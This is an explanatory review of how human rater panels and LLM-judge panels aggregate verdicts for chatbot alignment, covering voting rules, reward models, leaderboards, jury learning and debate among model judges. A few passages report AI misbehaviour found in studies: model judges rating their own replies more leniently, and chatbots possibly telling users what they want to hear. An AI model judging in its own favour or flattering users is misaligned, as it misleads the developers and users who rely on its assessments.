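Suppose a carer tells a chatbot that a parent with dementia keeps forgetting blood-pressure tablets, and asks what to do. Reply A tells the carer to check the parent's blood pressure twice a day, log every tablet and phone the clinic after each missed one. Reply B is vaguer and suggests a weekly pill box and talking to the pharmacist. Three clinicians, three carers and three members of the public discuss both replies, then privately score them from 1 to 10. The clinicians admire A's precision, but the carers say that nobody looking after a parent alone could keep up the routine.

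| | Clinicians | Carers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9, 9, 8 | 2, 3, 2 | 7, 8, 7 |
| Reply B | 6, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 6 | 6, 6, 5 |

The winner depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.11 | 5.67 | A |
| Median | 7 | 6 | A |
| Majority (raters who scored it higher) | 6 | 3 | A |
| Lowest group mean | 2.33 | 5.67 | B |
| Mean, with carers counted twice | 5.17 | 5.67 | B |

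Almost all the disagreement over A is between roles. The squared distances of A's nine scores from their mean add up to 68.9, and differences between the role averages account for 66.9 of that, or 97%. Randomly assigning the same nine scores to the roles would separate them this cleanly only about once in 140 tries. B's three role averages are identical, so none of the variation in its scores is between roles.

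### Arguments for and against each rule

The *mean* reflects how strongly people feel. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding up everyone's utilities, meaning how much each person gains from an outcome. But scores from 1 to 10 are only a rough substitute for utilities. A rater who uses the whole scale has more influence than one who stays between 5 and 7, even if they care equally. Raters can also exaggerate. If the carers had all given A a 1, the two means would have tied at 5.67.

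The *median* is harder to manipulate, because it stays at 7 whether the carers give A a 1 or a 6. For the same reason, a sincere and serious objection from a third of the panel has no effect on it.

A *majority* vote doesn't need a common scale, and most people consider it a fair way to settle a dispute. Its main weakness on value questions is that the same minority, here the carers, can lose on nearly every reply.

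The *lowest group mean* protects whichever group a reply serves worst, which is useful when a bad reply could seriously harm a few people. But it gives no weight to benefits for everyone else, so B would also beat a reply that scored 9 with clinicians and the public and 5.6 with carers. The result also depends on how the organiser groups the raters. If the groups had been age bands, each with one person from each role, A could have won by 5.67 to 5.33. Small groups add noise, since one rater's three-point error moves a three-person mean by a full point.

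*Extra weight* for one group is a compromise between these rules. B takes the lead once a carer counts for more than 1.4 times as much as anyone else. Adding two carers with similar views would have had the same effect, so the organiser sets weights even on a panel with equal votes, by choosing who fills the seats. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a similar problem in training. If RLHF treats all raters alike, the effects of slightly changing their weights cancel out only on average, so giving some raters more weight could still increase total welfare. Equal weights therefore need justifying as much as unequal ones. DemPO takes its weights from population quotas. Here, carers would get extra weight because they have to carry out the advice, and the organiser should fix the amount before seeing any scores.

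The product of the scores, which economists call *Nash welfare*, favours replies that nobody hates, but it still depends on every group's scores and not only the worst-off group's. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The means are equal, but the product favours the first reply. On the nine-rater panel, it favours B (a geometric mean of 5.65, against 5.25 for A). But the result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 points to every score makes A the winner, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

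A *veto* lets one group block a reply whatever the others think. Clinicians could reasonably have one over dangerous doses, because a friendly tone doesn't make up for that danger. On value questions, a veto gives a small group a lot of power, and if every group has one, the panel may approve nothing. Blocking a reply also leaves the carer who asked without an answer they need. An organiser who grants a veto can limit it to a named type of harm and require a written reason.

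A *minority report* is an objection published beside the unchanged verdict, for example: "Six of nine raters preferred A. All three carers scored it 3 or lower, because one person can't keep up the routine." Adding one takes little extra work, and the developer can see what to fix. But a training algorithm that receives only the label "A" can't use the report, and a company can publish objections for years without acting on them.

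In this case, the report could lead to a third reply that is better than both, as accurate as A but with a routine that one person can manage. If the developer has to choose now, B is the better choice, because the user is a carer and the carers know best whether the advice is usable. If the dispute were about the correct dose, the clinicians should settle it instead.

The developer could also avoid a single verdict by giving carers B and clinicians A. This works if the chatbot can tell them apart and the reply affects only the person who asked. Halpern and colleagues warn that such personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

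### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model on pairwise choices are using a voting rule, even if nobody chose it. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a model that can assign any reward to any reply, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks replies by their *Borda score*, the share of comparisons a reply wins against a randomly drawn alternative. If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority winner, the ranking instead follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many other replies each reply beats.

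These rules can disagree. Suppose the developer also asks the nine-rater panel to rank Reply C. Everyone ranks it below B, but the carers still prefer it to A. The developer then adds Reply D, a paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below C.

| Replies compared | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 67% | 33% | A |
| A, B, C | 67% | 67% | A |
| A, B, C, D | 67% | 78% | A |

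A beats every rival by six votes to three, so it always wins under Copeland. B wins under Borda once D is added, because B beats C and D unanimously. A developer who keeps all the votes would train the chatbot towards B, and one who keeps only the majority labels would train it towards A.

A paraphrase of a bad reply can determine whether A or B wins, which is odd because no rater changed their mind about either. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates *clones*. They are a particular problem for language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with close neighbours, so that C and D together count for about as much as one distinct reply. The developer still has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as neighbours.

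Borda's defenders like that it favors broadly acceptable replies. Critics object that it rewards blandness, and B is the blander reply. Real reward models can do worse than either rule, because one set of parameters has to score every reply. Halpern and colleagues prove that a simple reward model of this kind can rank a reply below one that every rater thought was worse.

Researchers have developed ways to choose the aggregation rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) derives training objectives that approximate Borda, Copeland or the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who learned separate rewards for each party and then trained a model on utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian objectives. These correspond roughly to the mean, the product and the lowest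 group mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

The rule also affects what data the organiser has to collect. With only one anonymous choice from each rater, the organiser can't tell an indifferent panel from an evenly divided one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the different types of voter, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Asking raters to choose the best of three replies, or recording how long they take to answer, can also indicate how strongly they feel. An organiser who wants to use the lowest group mean should therefore record each rater's role and collect scores, or at least several choices, from each person.

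A *maximal lottery* instead chooses among replies at random. The organiser sets the probabilities so that no alternative would beat the lottery in an average majority vote. This helps when majorities form a cycle, as they did when the patient, the pharmacist and the physician first ranked the options for the missed tablet. In that case, the lottery would give each of the three options a probability of one third. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model towards a lottery of this kind directly from pairwise preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, maximal lotteries have the smallest possible worst-case loss of total welfare among rules that use only anonymous comparisons.

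This is a good guarantee for tasks such as creative writing, where variety is welcome. Treating two people differently at random when they ask the same medical question is harder to defend. A lottery also doesn't protect a consistent minority. On the nine-rater panel, A beats B outright, so the lottery would choose A every time.

### When the same people keep losing

Public leaderboards rank AI models using the same kind of votes. On LMArena, for instance, users compare replies from two unnamed models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, shows what such a ranking can hide by comparing two imaginary populations of users who rank six models, a to f.

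| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 60% rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% the exact reverse | Ten equal groups with ten different rankings |
| Any two models | 60% prefer the one earlier in the alphabet | The same |
| Leaderboard | a, b, c, d, e, f | The same |
| Users whose favourite is in the top three | 60% | 100% |

The pairwise results are the same for both populations, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the populations. In Population 1, the same 40% of people lose every comparison, and the top three models are their three least favorite, while in Population 2 the people who lose one comparison win others.

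Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called *local stability*. A top-$k$ list passes if, for every model outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a top three, the limit is 33%. Population 1's top three fails because 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. Moving f into the top three would fix this. Their method for building better rankings requires several comparisons from each user, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

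They tested it on simulated users based on LMArena data, grouped into one cluster for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a cluster had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. The new rankings passed at every length. The simulation shows that the problem can occur with realistic rankings, but because the researchers constructed the clusters themselves, it doesn't show how many real users a leaderboard serves badly.

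A panel organiser can check for the same problem by storing an anonymous identifier and a role with every vote. Suppose nine raters judge 100 pairs and every vote splits six to three. If the minority changes from pair to pair, each rater will be outvoted about 33 times. If the carers are outvoted 90 times each, they are a permanent minority, which the organiser could not have seen from the individual results.

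### Juries made of predictions

An organiser who wants to know how a different panel would have voted can recruit one or try to predict its votes. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed an influential method for predicting a panel's votes on whether online comments are toxic. They argued that developers should openly choose whose views a system follows, instead of defaulting to the majority view of whoever labelled the data.

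1. **Learn about the raters.** The data contained 107,620 comments and ratings by 17,280 people, with five people scoring each comment from 0 to 4. The model combines a comment's text with information about the individual rater and the groups they belong to, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like.
2. **Allocate the seats.** The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and can require more jurors from the group that a comment targets.
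3. **Predict the scores.** The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's score and calculates a mean for each jury.
4. **Report the result.** The verdict is the median of these means. The software also shows how individual jurors would vote and how often other juries of the same type would disagree.

It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors. In a hypothetical jury of four clinicians, four carers and four members of the public, each juror scores Replies A and B like the average member of their role. A wins with a mean score of 6.11 to B's 5.67. Giving one clinician's seat to a carer lowers A's mean to 5.58, and B wins.

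The model's predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. A version given only people's groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The gain was especially large for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries. The share of non-white jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share in the original data, and the juries changed 14% of the standard classifier's classifications. *The Consensus Trap* cites this result as evidence that a jury's make-up matters. However, some of the changes may have come from better predictions than the standard classifier's, instead of from a different jury.

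Predicted jurors are useful for finding outputs whose ratings depend on the choice of panel. They can't replace a deliberating panel, because a prediction that carers will give A a 2 doesn't include the reason, and nobody can persuade a predicted juror with a new fact. The approach also gives considerable power to whoever allocates the seats. Gordon and colleagues defend it as progress, but with the significant condition that it is "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor".

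People's values also change, so a stored jury goes out of date. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to update it. A large initial dataset provides a few shared dimensions of preference, and each juror is a set of weights on those dimensions, so fitting a new juror takes only a small number of comparisons. To answer, the chatbot generates several candidates, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

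For the updates, Freedman suggests a *sliding-window jury*, which recruits new jurors in each period and drops those older than a fixed number of periods. A longer window gives a larger jury, but its members' views are older. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per period and the window covers $\omega$ periods, the error from outdated views is at most

$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

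With five periods, that is twice the change in a single period. Sampling error and mistakes in estimating jurors' preferences add to it.

Freedman tried the method on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who voted on replies about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. When all the jurors came from the same century, the four rules picked the same reply in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on one of the three questions. On gender equality, for example, instant-runoff voting and Borda chose different replies. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand and used only three questions, so the results illustrate a pattern but don't estimate its size. The pattern makes sense, though, and it means the choice of rule matters most on the mixed panels that organisers assemble for value questions.

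### Public votes on principles

Ratings can also be turned into written principles, which people can read and criticise more easily than a reward model. In an early example, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues worked with Anthropic to ask 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants used a platform called Polis and didn't talk to each other.

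Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then ranked the 275 statements that remained after moderation by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the groups:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. A statement with 95% support in a group that makes up 80% of participants, and 50% in the other group, scores 0.475, even though 86% of all participants agree with it. That is below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the statement would fail, and the rule gives each group something close to a veto.

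If the organiser asked the nine raters which reply they prefer, neither would pass, because each has no support in at least one role. If the organiser asked which replies score at least 5, B would get the full score and A would get zero. The number of groups also affects the score, since 90% support in each of five groups multiplies to only 0.59.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally on language and mathematics tests, and the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But the researchers chose the cut-off only so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, like Anthropic's.

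### OpenAI's survey and the CoVal rubrics

OpenAI's 2025 survey started from the company's existing rules for chatbot behaviour. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and the judgments of a model applying OpenAI's rules matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

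Only OpenAI's staff deliberated. They weighed proposed changes against safety policy, practical constraints and risks such as mass manipulation, then adopted some and rejected others. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each issue in isolation. They might, for example, have considered whether a chatbot should write erotica without thinking about children's safety. The company didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. In Coyne's terms, the company used the ratings as evidence and kept authority for itself.

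*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also collected criteria for good replies from the same participants and turned them into rubrics for 986 prompts. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write their own. The dataset comes in two versions.

*CoVal-full* keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. If a reply meets a set of criteria $M$, and $n_c$ people gave criterion $c$ a mean rating of $\bar{r}_c$, its score is

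$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{c \in M} \bar{r}_c \times \sqrt[4]{n_c}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Suppose the rubric for the carer's question has three criteria.

| Criterion | Mean rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to call a pharmacist | 8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Suggests a routine that one person can manage | 6 | 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Blames the user for missed tablets | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

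The highest possible total is 22, so a reply that mentions the pharmacist but blames the user scores 6/22, or 0.27. Because of the fourth root, a criterion with 16 raters has only twice the weight of one with a single rater, so an unusual idea can still affect the score. But only the person who wrote such a criterion rated it, since participants didn't see each other's criteria. In a discussion, the carer who wrote the second criterion could have explained it to the clinicians, and all of them could have rated it.

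*CoVal-core* is a shorter list, usually of four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and a reply's score is the share of them it meets. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants. For example, when a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full rubric included one criterion for giving relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary, but the core rubric included neither. CoVal-full can also lose disagreement, though only in its scores. If half the raters give a criterion 8 and the other half give it −8, the mean is zero and the criterion has no effect.

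To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank three replies to each of up to 20 prompts. The replies were the crowd's favourite from the original survey and two rewrites of it. Individuals preferred the reply with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rubrics matched the crowd's average ranking more closely, with CoVal-full ordering 75% of pairs correctly and CoVal-core 76%.

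We would expect a gap between these results when people disagree. On the nine-rater panel, a score that put A first would match the crowd's ranking perfectly but agree with only six of the raters. A rubric can therefore look accurate against the crowd while repeatedly getting the same people's preferences wrong. The test may also have been easier than predicting choices between ordinary replies, because the researchers had written one of the two new versions to meet more of the rubric's criteria.

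CoVal's main advantage over a reward model is that readers can see why a reply lost. In one example, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. A reply lost a point because it didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Somebody who thinks a chatbot shouldn't encourage this can delete the criterion and recalculate the scores. A deliberating panel could also use the rubrics, by discussing the few criteria that change which reply wins.

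### Deliberation as a standard for AI influence

Besides evaluating single replies, researchers can use the results of deliberation to evaluate how a chatbot changes its users' opinions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) do this in *DeliberationBench*. People disagree about which opinions a chatbot should encourage, but they may find it easier to agree on a fair process for changing opinions. The researchers chose deliberative polls as that process and compared the opinion changes in the polls with those after conversations with AI.

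The standard came from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals on taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their opinions on one group of proposals, talked to one of six AI models and then answered again. Three quarters discussed the proposals. The rest talked about travel, to show whether using a chatbot or answering twice was enough to change opinions.

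Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but it did not appear among people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

On the ten-point scale, however, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. That rise was not clearly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and stayed about the same after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely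 to do, but they didn't test this.

The main result is reassuring about the average direction of influence, but an average can't show whether the same kinds of people changed their minds for similar reasons. The standard is also imperfect because organisers choose what goes into the briefing materials, Meta sponsored the poll about chatbots, and facts change after a poll ends. An AI model could also depart from a poll's result because it gave users better information than the participants had.

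For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially where a model's influence would benefit the company that made it. For example, if a chatbot made users more willing to share their data while a deliberative poll made participants less willing, developers would have a good reason to read the conversations.

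## Panels made up of language models

A panel of language models can evaluate in minutes a large set of chatbot answers that people would need many hours to discuss, and a developer can run the panel again after every change to the chatbot. This speed is useful only if the models reach the same verdicts as suitable people would. Researchers have tested three main designs, which differ in whether the models see each other's views and in the roles they play.

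### Three designs

Suppose a developer wants a panel of models to score the answer about the missed blood-pressure tablet.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed the "Panel of LLM evaluators" (PoLL) in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. The panel's judges never see each other's scores.

1. **Choose the judges.** The developer picks several models from different companies.
2. **Score.** Each model receives the same instructions and scores the answer alone.
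3. **Pool.** A formula combines the scores. Verga and colleagues used the most common verdict for yes-or-no questions and the mean for scores from 1 to 5.

*Judges who debate.* Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, had copies of a single model play different roles and respond to each other.

1. **Assign roles.** Every copy gets the same task but a different description of who it is, such as a member of the public or a critic.
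2. **Discuss.** The copies either speak in turn, so that later speakers see what earlier ones wrote, or write at the same time and read each other's comments afterwards. In a third version, an extra model summarises each round.
3. **Combine.** After a fixed number of rounds, ChatEval takes a majority vote if the task is to choose between two replies, and otherwise averages the scores. The copies don't have to agree.

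*Debates within stakeholder groups.* *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of such systems, describes MAJ-Eval, a 2025 design that builds its roles from documents.

1. **Find the criteria.** A model reads papers or guidelines about the field and extracts the qualities that matter, such as clinical accuracy and readability for medical text.
2. **Write the personas.** Each quality becomes a character, such as a clinician who cares about accuracy.
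3. **Debate within groups.** Doctors discuss the answer with doctors, patients with patients, and carers with carers.
4. **Summarise.** Another model combines the groups' feedback into final scores.

ChatEval's critic has a task role, while MAJ-Eval's patients and doctors have stakeholder roles. When judging the tablet answer, MAJ-Eval's simulated patients could raise only concerns found in its documents or that the model already associates with patients. The final summary can also hide disagreement between groups, just as a mean can, so a developer should keep each group's score.

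### The early results

Verga and colleagues built their panel from three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge. In one set of tests, the judges decided whether a chatbot's reply to a factual question contained the known correct answer. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

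| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| PoLL | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run. But its best member did almost as well alone, and did slightly better on HotpotQA. Some of the gap also came from GPT-4's instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to "overthink" the Natural Questions task, its kappa rose to 0.725.

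The panel is arguably a safer default than any single judge, because the best single judge changed from one dataset to another, while the panel was always at or near the top. The panel also treated different chatbots more evenly. In another test, each model that served as a judge rated itself more generously than the other judges did, and pooling their judgements dilutes that favouritism.

Pooling verdicts can't remove mistakes that the judges share. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 90% of the time. If they give identical verdicts on half the items, perhaps because they learned from similar text, and make independent mistakes on the rest, the majority is right 85% of the time.

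ChatEval has been influential, but its gains from debate were small. Chan and colleagues used 80 open-ended questions, each with answers from two chatbots, and took the majority preference of three people as correct. A single GPT-3.5 judge agreed with that preference on 53.8% of questions, and two debating copies agreed on 60.0%, a gain of five questions. For GPT-4, debate raised agreement from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two questions. An earlier method called FairEval, in which one model judges each pair repeatedly and in both orders, came within one question of debate in both cases, so much of the benefit may come from asking more than once.

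On a set of chatbot dialogues, ChatEval's average correlation with human ratings was 0.684, compared with 0.658 for a single GPT-4 judge with the same prompt, an improvement of about 4%. Yu credits ChatEval with a 10–16% improvement over a single judge, but those percentages come from a comparison with G-Eval, a different scoring method.

The most influential finding, from Chan and colleagues, was that debate between two copies of GPT-3.5 no longer did meaningfully better than a single judge when both copies had the same role description, that of an "annotator". This suggests that different instructions lead copies of a model to notice different things. The result is thin evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one old model and the benefit of debate was about five questions.

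Yu also reports that MAJ-Eval came closer than single judges to experts' ratings in both education and medicine. By 2025, several teams had reported that debating models agreed more closely with people. These teams mostly measured average agreement, which can improve while other faults get worse.

### What debate does to a judge's biases

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate makes model judges more or less biased. In the debate, a judge compares two replies, then a critic responds, following instructions that encourage disagreement. The judge keeps or changes its verdict, and the exchange continues for three rounds.

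The researchers ran each comparison twice, once normally and once with a change to the prompt that shouldn't affect which reply is better. The *consistency rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same verdict in both runs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The table shows the results of tests for four biases on 480 pairs with one combination of models, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as judge and DeepSeek-V3 as critic.

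| Bias | Change to the prompt | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the order of the replies | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |
| Verbosity | Make one reply longer | 0.736 | 0.640 | 0.644 |
| Bandwagon | Add that most people prefer one reply | 0.728 | 0.642 | 0.675 |
| Chain of thought | Have the judge work through the task first | 0.795 | 0.644 | 0.646 |

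Swapping the order of the replies changed 23% of the verdicts before the debate and 41% after one round, the largest fall in position consistency for any pairing. With Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, position consistency fell only from 0.772 to 0.754. Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing and every bias, including pairings with GPT-4o-mini, and further rounds did little to restore it.

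A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always chose the reply with more vowels would give the same verdict in either order, but its verdicts would be useless. The measure also mixes bias with chance, because two identical debates might end differently. Part of the fall in consistency could therefore mean only that debates are less repeatable. The last row is harder to call a bias, since thinking a task through can be a good reason to change a verdict. Even so, a developer doesn't want 41% of comparisons to depend on the order of the two replies.

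ChatEval's results can still be valid even if its judges preferred whichever answer came first. Chan and colleagues corrected for answer order in both the single-judge and debate conditions, which would largely cancel out that preference. A developer who copies the debate without this correction may get a worse judge than the single model they started with.

Ma and colleagues also tested a *meta-judge*, a model that reads several independent verdicts and then either selects one or writes its own. It resisted the biases better, plausibly because every judge had settled on a verdict before seeing an argument against it. Overall, it was less consistent than a single judge, but usually by no more than about 2%. A larger pool of judges sometimes reduced position bias. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a verdict after reading those of four models, its position consistency on a second dataset was 0.854, compared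 with 0.793 when it judged alone.

The effect of debate also depends on the critic's biases. In a further test, the researchers modified a critic so that the order of the replies couldn't affect it. GPT-4o-mini's position consistency was 0.793 when it judged alone, 0.667 after one round with a copy of itself, and 0.817 after one round with the modified critic. Debate can therefore reduce bias as well as increase it, but nobody has a critic that is free of every bias.

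### When the judges agree and the clinicians don't

Judges can be consistent, agree with each other and still differ from the people they stand in for. Afrasyab (2026), a physician, tested this with newer models in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, using 50 medical conversations from HealthBench with the second half of the user's last message deleted. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash replied to the conversations and then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it recognised that information was missing, for example by asking a question, instead of answering with unwarranted confidence.

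The panel did well on reliability. Pairs of judges agreed on 88% of the replies on average, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.65. The panel also ranked the four models in the same order no matter which judge Afrasyab removed.

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab then labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician passed 52% and the more lenient one 70%, while the four judges passed between 66% and 84%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges passed.

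Pooling the verdicts didn't reliably help. The table shows agreement with each clinician, measured by kappa.

| Who has to pass the reply | Stricter clinician | More lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| At least two of the four | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of the four | 0.39 | 0.33 |
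| All four | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The two clinicians' agreement with each other was only 0.47, so no judge could match both of them closely. With only 50 replies, the margins of error are wide and overlap heavily, so the table can't show which rule is best. Requiring all four judges to pass a reply probably suits the stricter clinician because it is a stricter rule. Under this rule, the panel passed 8 replies that this clinician rejected, compared with 16 when two judges were enough. That is a good reason to use it where a wrong approval is dangerous, whether or not it comes closer to an average clinician.

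The test had flaws. Afrasyab's audit of 33 prompts found that 24 broke off mid-word and that 14 were still answerable. But on the replies where important clinical information was missing, the gap between the judges and the clinicians' majority was wider. The judges were also more often unanimous on such prompts, so they tended to agree most where their agreement was least informative.

The study's results are also a reason for caution about letting a model mark its own work. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, close to the highest. Some of this gap reflects GPT-5.5's general leniency, and the remaining favouritism wasn't statistically significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four developers, the pattern had a p-value of 0.04, the smallest the test could produce, since there are only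 24 ways to match four judges with four models.

### Assigning blame in everyday dilemmas

*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) examines how models settle moral questions, which lack the expert standard available for medical accuracy. The study used 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were chosen because they had divided commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed them in various combinations and could blame the writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

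In the *simultaneous* format, the models gave their first verdicts without seeing each other's, then read each other's explanations. In the *sequential* format, they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. The order made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

| Format | Agreed in the first round |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 66% |
| Claude first, then GPT-4.1 | Nearly 90% |
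| GPT-4.1 first, then Claude | About 40% |

When the models gave their first verdicts without seeing each other's, GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict in only 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, whereas Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. In the other format, when GPT-4.1 spoke second, it usually agreed with what it had just read.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to estimate this pull toward verdicts already given in the round. Each verdict GPT-4.1 saw multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict by 8.68. The multiplier was 5.21 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have a 20% chance of blaming the writer (odds of 0.25), seeing one other model blame the writer would raise that chance to 68% (odds of 2.17). Claude's chance would rise only from 20% to 21%.

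A developer who ran only the sequential format would see the models agree quickly and might wrongly conclude that the case was clear. Even in the simultaneous format, pairs of models agreed within four rounds on 83% to 91% of dilemmas that had split human readers. When all three models took turns, they agreed on nearly all of them. A model panel's consensus on a value question is therefore poor evidence that people would agree.

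The instructions contributed to this by telling the models that their "number one priority is to determine the correct verdict", which presupposes that there is one. When the researchers also asked the models to seek consensus, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Agreement rose by only 1 to 10 percentage points, partly because the two models sometimes swapped verdicts.

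The models chosen for a panel also bring values that the development team may not have intended. GPT-4.1's responses appealed more often to personal autonomy and boundaries, while those from Claude and Gemini put more emphasis on empathy and constructive dialogue. GPT-4.1's first verdicts were that the writer was not at fault in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and newer models may lean differently, but developers can measure any model's leaning in the same way.

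### Models that answer neutrally but judge decisively

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots that give balanced answers on controversial topics often lose that balance when they are used as judges.

The researchers collected about 900 questions on which people can reasonably differ, from moral dilemmas to "Is it better to have a large social circle than a few close friends?" Each model first answered directly and could say that the matter was debatable. It then judged arguments for the two sides in three ways: comparing them, scoring each separately, and picking the winner of a three-round debate. A tie or two equal scores counted as neutral. For questions about public controversies, the table shows how much less often each model was neutral as a judge than when it answered directly.

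| Fall in neutral verdicts (percentage points) | Comparing two arguments | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84 | 46 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 61 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90 | 55 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 66 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 87 | 68 | 59 |

These figures partly reflect a change in the question, since a person can think an issue is open and still find one essay about it better argued. Radharapu and colleagues observed that the judges paid attention to the quality of reasoning and often gave equal scores to two well-written arguments. Neutrality isn't always right either, since a developer may want a chatbot to take a position on some disputed matters.

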